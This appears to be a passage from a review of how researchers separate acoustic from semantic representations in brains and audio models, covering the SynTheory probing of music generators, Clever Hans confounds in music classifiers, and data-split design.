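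Giordano and colleagues also used functional MRI recordings of five people listening to 288 sounds. In Heschl's gyrus, an early stage of auditory cortex, only the acoustic models explained a significant amount of variance that the other models did not. In the superior temporal gyrus, a later stage, the networks predicted variance that the other two groups of models together did not. The networks' middle layers gave the best predictions, and a network with random weights did not show this advantage. Giordano and colleagues conclude that the superior temporal gyrus represents sounds at a level between acoustics and meaning.

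The part that only the networks explained could still include acoustic detail that none of the five acoustic models measured. The behavioural analysis held out people but not sounds, so the regression could adapt to peculiarities of those 80 recordings, which favours groups with more predictors. The acoustic and network groups each supplied 30 sets of distances, while the text models supplied only three. The brain analysis is less prone to this problem because it held out both people and sounds.

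### Choosing sounds to separate the explanations

Later experiments changed which sounds were used instead of relying on the regression. In *Optimal stimulus selection for dissociating acoustic and semantic processing of natural sounds*, Araújo Vitória, Plegat and colleagues (2024) started with 1,377 recordings in 240 categories. An optimisation program picked 150 of them, with at most two per category, so that similarity in a middle layer of the sound network Yamnet was as independent as possible of similarity in the text model word2vec. The program's measure of dependence between the two was 6.91, compared with about 36 for random selections.

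Seven people then rated pairs of sounds and pairs of written labels. Yamnet matched the sound ratings well and word2vec barely did, but word2vec matched the label ratings better. This suggests that some of the semantic contribution in the 2023 sound judgements came from the natural link between sound and category. But category could have had little effect in this design, because few pairs shared one. The 150 sounds form 11,175 pairs, of which at most 75 come from the same category, so a random set of 300 pairs would contain about two same-category pairs.

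Plegat, Marinato and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of natural sounds representation in the human brain*, played the same 150 sounds to 21 people while recording the magnetic fields of their brains. They corrected the scores for the number of predictors and added two networks that differ only in whether they were trained to predict sound categories or the word2vec vectors of the labels. The later layers of the word2vec network best predicted the brain recordings between 500 and 800 milliseconds after a sound began. Text models applied to the labels did much worse than networks that process the sound.

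The two networks share an architecture, but their training targets could still have taught them to extract different acoustic details.

### Chords, scales and tempos

Music theory allows cleaner separation, because a computer can play the same chord on any instrument. Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, used this to build SynTheory, a set of synthetic recordings for probing the music generators Jukebox and MusicGen. Its chord recordings cover

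12 root notes × 4 chord types × 92 instruments × 3 arrangements of the notes = 13,248.

The scale recordings combine seven scales with 12 starting notes, the same 92 instruments and two directions. The tempo recordings are metronome clicks at every whole-number tempo from 50 to 210 beats per minute, with five click sounds and five starting offsets.

Every instrument plays every type of chord, so recognising a flute doesn't help identify whether the chord is major or minor. This is rarely true of recordings of real music.

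Wei and colleagues compared the generators with handcrafted features, including spectrograms, MFCCs and chroma, which measures the energy in each of the 12 notes of the octave regardless of register. The table gives R² for tempo and accuracy for everything else.

| Source of the features | Chords | Scales | Tempos | Chord progressions | Average, all seven concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
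| MusicGen, small | 0.990 | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| Chroma | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.847 | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| All handcrafted features | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.936 |

On chords, the handcrafted features do slightly better than MusicGen, whose accuracy is 99 percent. Without the last two rows, that accuracy would look like strong evidence that MusicGen had learned harmony. Wei and colleagues conclude that the generators encode music theory, which is true in the sense that a probe can extract it. They also call for harder tests that cannot be solved with simple features. They did not test untrained versions of the generators.

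Much of a probe's accuracy on chords may come from the probe itself rather than from the audio model. C major consists of C, E and G, and C minor of C, E flat and G. Each of the 12 notes belongs to three major chords and three minor ones. A linear probe's scores for the 12 major chords therefore add up to the same total as its scores for the 12 minor ones, whatever weights it gives the notes, so it cannot separate the two types perfectly from a list of notes. A probe with a hidden layer can do so by memorising which combinations of notes are major. The four chord types form only 40 distinct combinations, and Wei and colleagues gave the probes for the generators' main networks a hidden layer of 512 units.

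They describe a 70/15/15 split of the chord data but don't mention holding out any root notes or instruments. Holding out the root B, for instance, would show whether a probe trained on the other 11 roots can recognise B major. If a linear probe could do this, it would be much better evidence that the model represents "major" as such.

The generators' advantage on chord progressions may also show only that their vectors retain some information about earlier sounds. Six of the 19 progressions contain the same four chords in different orders. Averaging handcrafted features over time removes most of the information about order, whereas a generator's layers mix earlier sounds into each vector before the averaging.

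Tempo had a stricter split, which kept the slowest and fastest 15 percent of tempos out of training. Average energy is still a simple cue, because it rises with tempo. A four-second clip contains about three clicks at 50 beats per minute and 14 at 210.

*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) looks for concepts without choosing the labels in advance. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) also starts from features found inside the models, then tests groups of them on chords and keys in several music collections, with linear probes as a baseline. *The MUSE Benchmark* (2025) tests audio language models on 200 newly recorded pieces, including a task that asks them to match chord sequences across musical styles.

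Using varied music makes a shortcut tied to one synthesiser less likely to work, but it brings back the links between harmony, instrument and genre that SynTheory removed. The labels are also less certain. *SheetSage2* (2026), a music transcription system, predicts probabilities partly because listeners can interpret the same chord in different ways.

### Music classifiers and Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) applied the lesson to programs that classify music. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a post about that paper, Sturm defines a "horse" as a system that appears to perform a remarkable human feat but works "by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)".

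Researchers can test a genre classifier for confounds by changing a property of the sound that should not affect its answer. If accuracy collapses even though the music's genre is unchanged, the original score depended on that property. In two experiments, Sturm found that three leading systems with excellent scores relied on such confounds.

*Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (Qin and Lerch, 2019) used pitch-shifted recordings to show that a genre classifier may depend on tuning, even though a slight change in pitch does not change a song's genre.

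This method can expose a cue that is present throughout a collection, which a held-out test set from the same collection can't. If all the jazz in a collection came from old records, for example, a classifier could use the hiss to identify jazz in both the training and test data. But the researcher has to think of the cue first, and the edit must not damage the music in other ways.

*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) examines whether models that rate the quality of music use genre as a shortcut. Its test collections contain equal numbers of recordings from each of 10 genres. It compares the models with human preferences separately for songs of the same genre and songs of different genres. A model that had only learned to favour pop could do well when the genres differ, but would have little basis for choosing between songs of the same genre.

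### Crossing category with sound

These cases suggest testing probes on examples where a category and its typical sound don't occur together. A probe trained to detect dogs from barking, for instance, could be tested on a dog's panting, which doesn't sound like a bark, and on a seal's bark, which does. A probe that relies on the sound of barking would miss the dog and mistake the seal for one.

Researchers can sometimes synthesise the combinations they need. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) made artificial sounds that produce the same response as natural ones in a standard acoustic model, then compared the brain's responses to both. Xing, Formisano and Riecke (2025) did roughly the opposite, making synthetic sounds that were acoustically unlike natural speech and music but produced similar category responses in the brain and in behaviour. Researchers could use the same pairs of natural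 and synthetic sounds to test a probe.

The training and test data also need to differ in whatever could supply a shortcut:

- For chords, the test should use new instruments, and new root notes if the claim is about chord types in general.
- For everyday sounds, it should use new recordings, because two clips cut from one recording share its background noise and microphone.
- For genre, it should use new artists, because a classifier can recognise a singer or a studio's production style.

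The last two problems affected GTZAN, a widely used genre collection that contains repeated recordings and artists. *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?* (2014) found that accounting for these flaws dramatically changed the results of earlier work on learned features. *DDSynth-RL* (2026) avoids a similar leak by keeping all four renderings made with the same synthesiser settings in the same data split. Its dataset contains about 215,000 of these four-sound groups.

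A split by instrument would be easy to add to SynTheory. Training on 70 of the 92 instruments and testing on the other 22 would show whether the chord scores hold for new timbres. Each instrument family should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, since one electric piano is hardly a new timbre to a probe trained on another.
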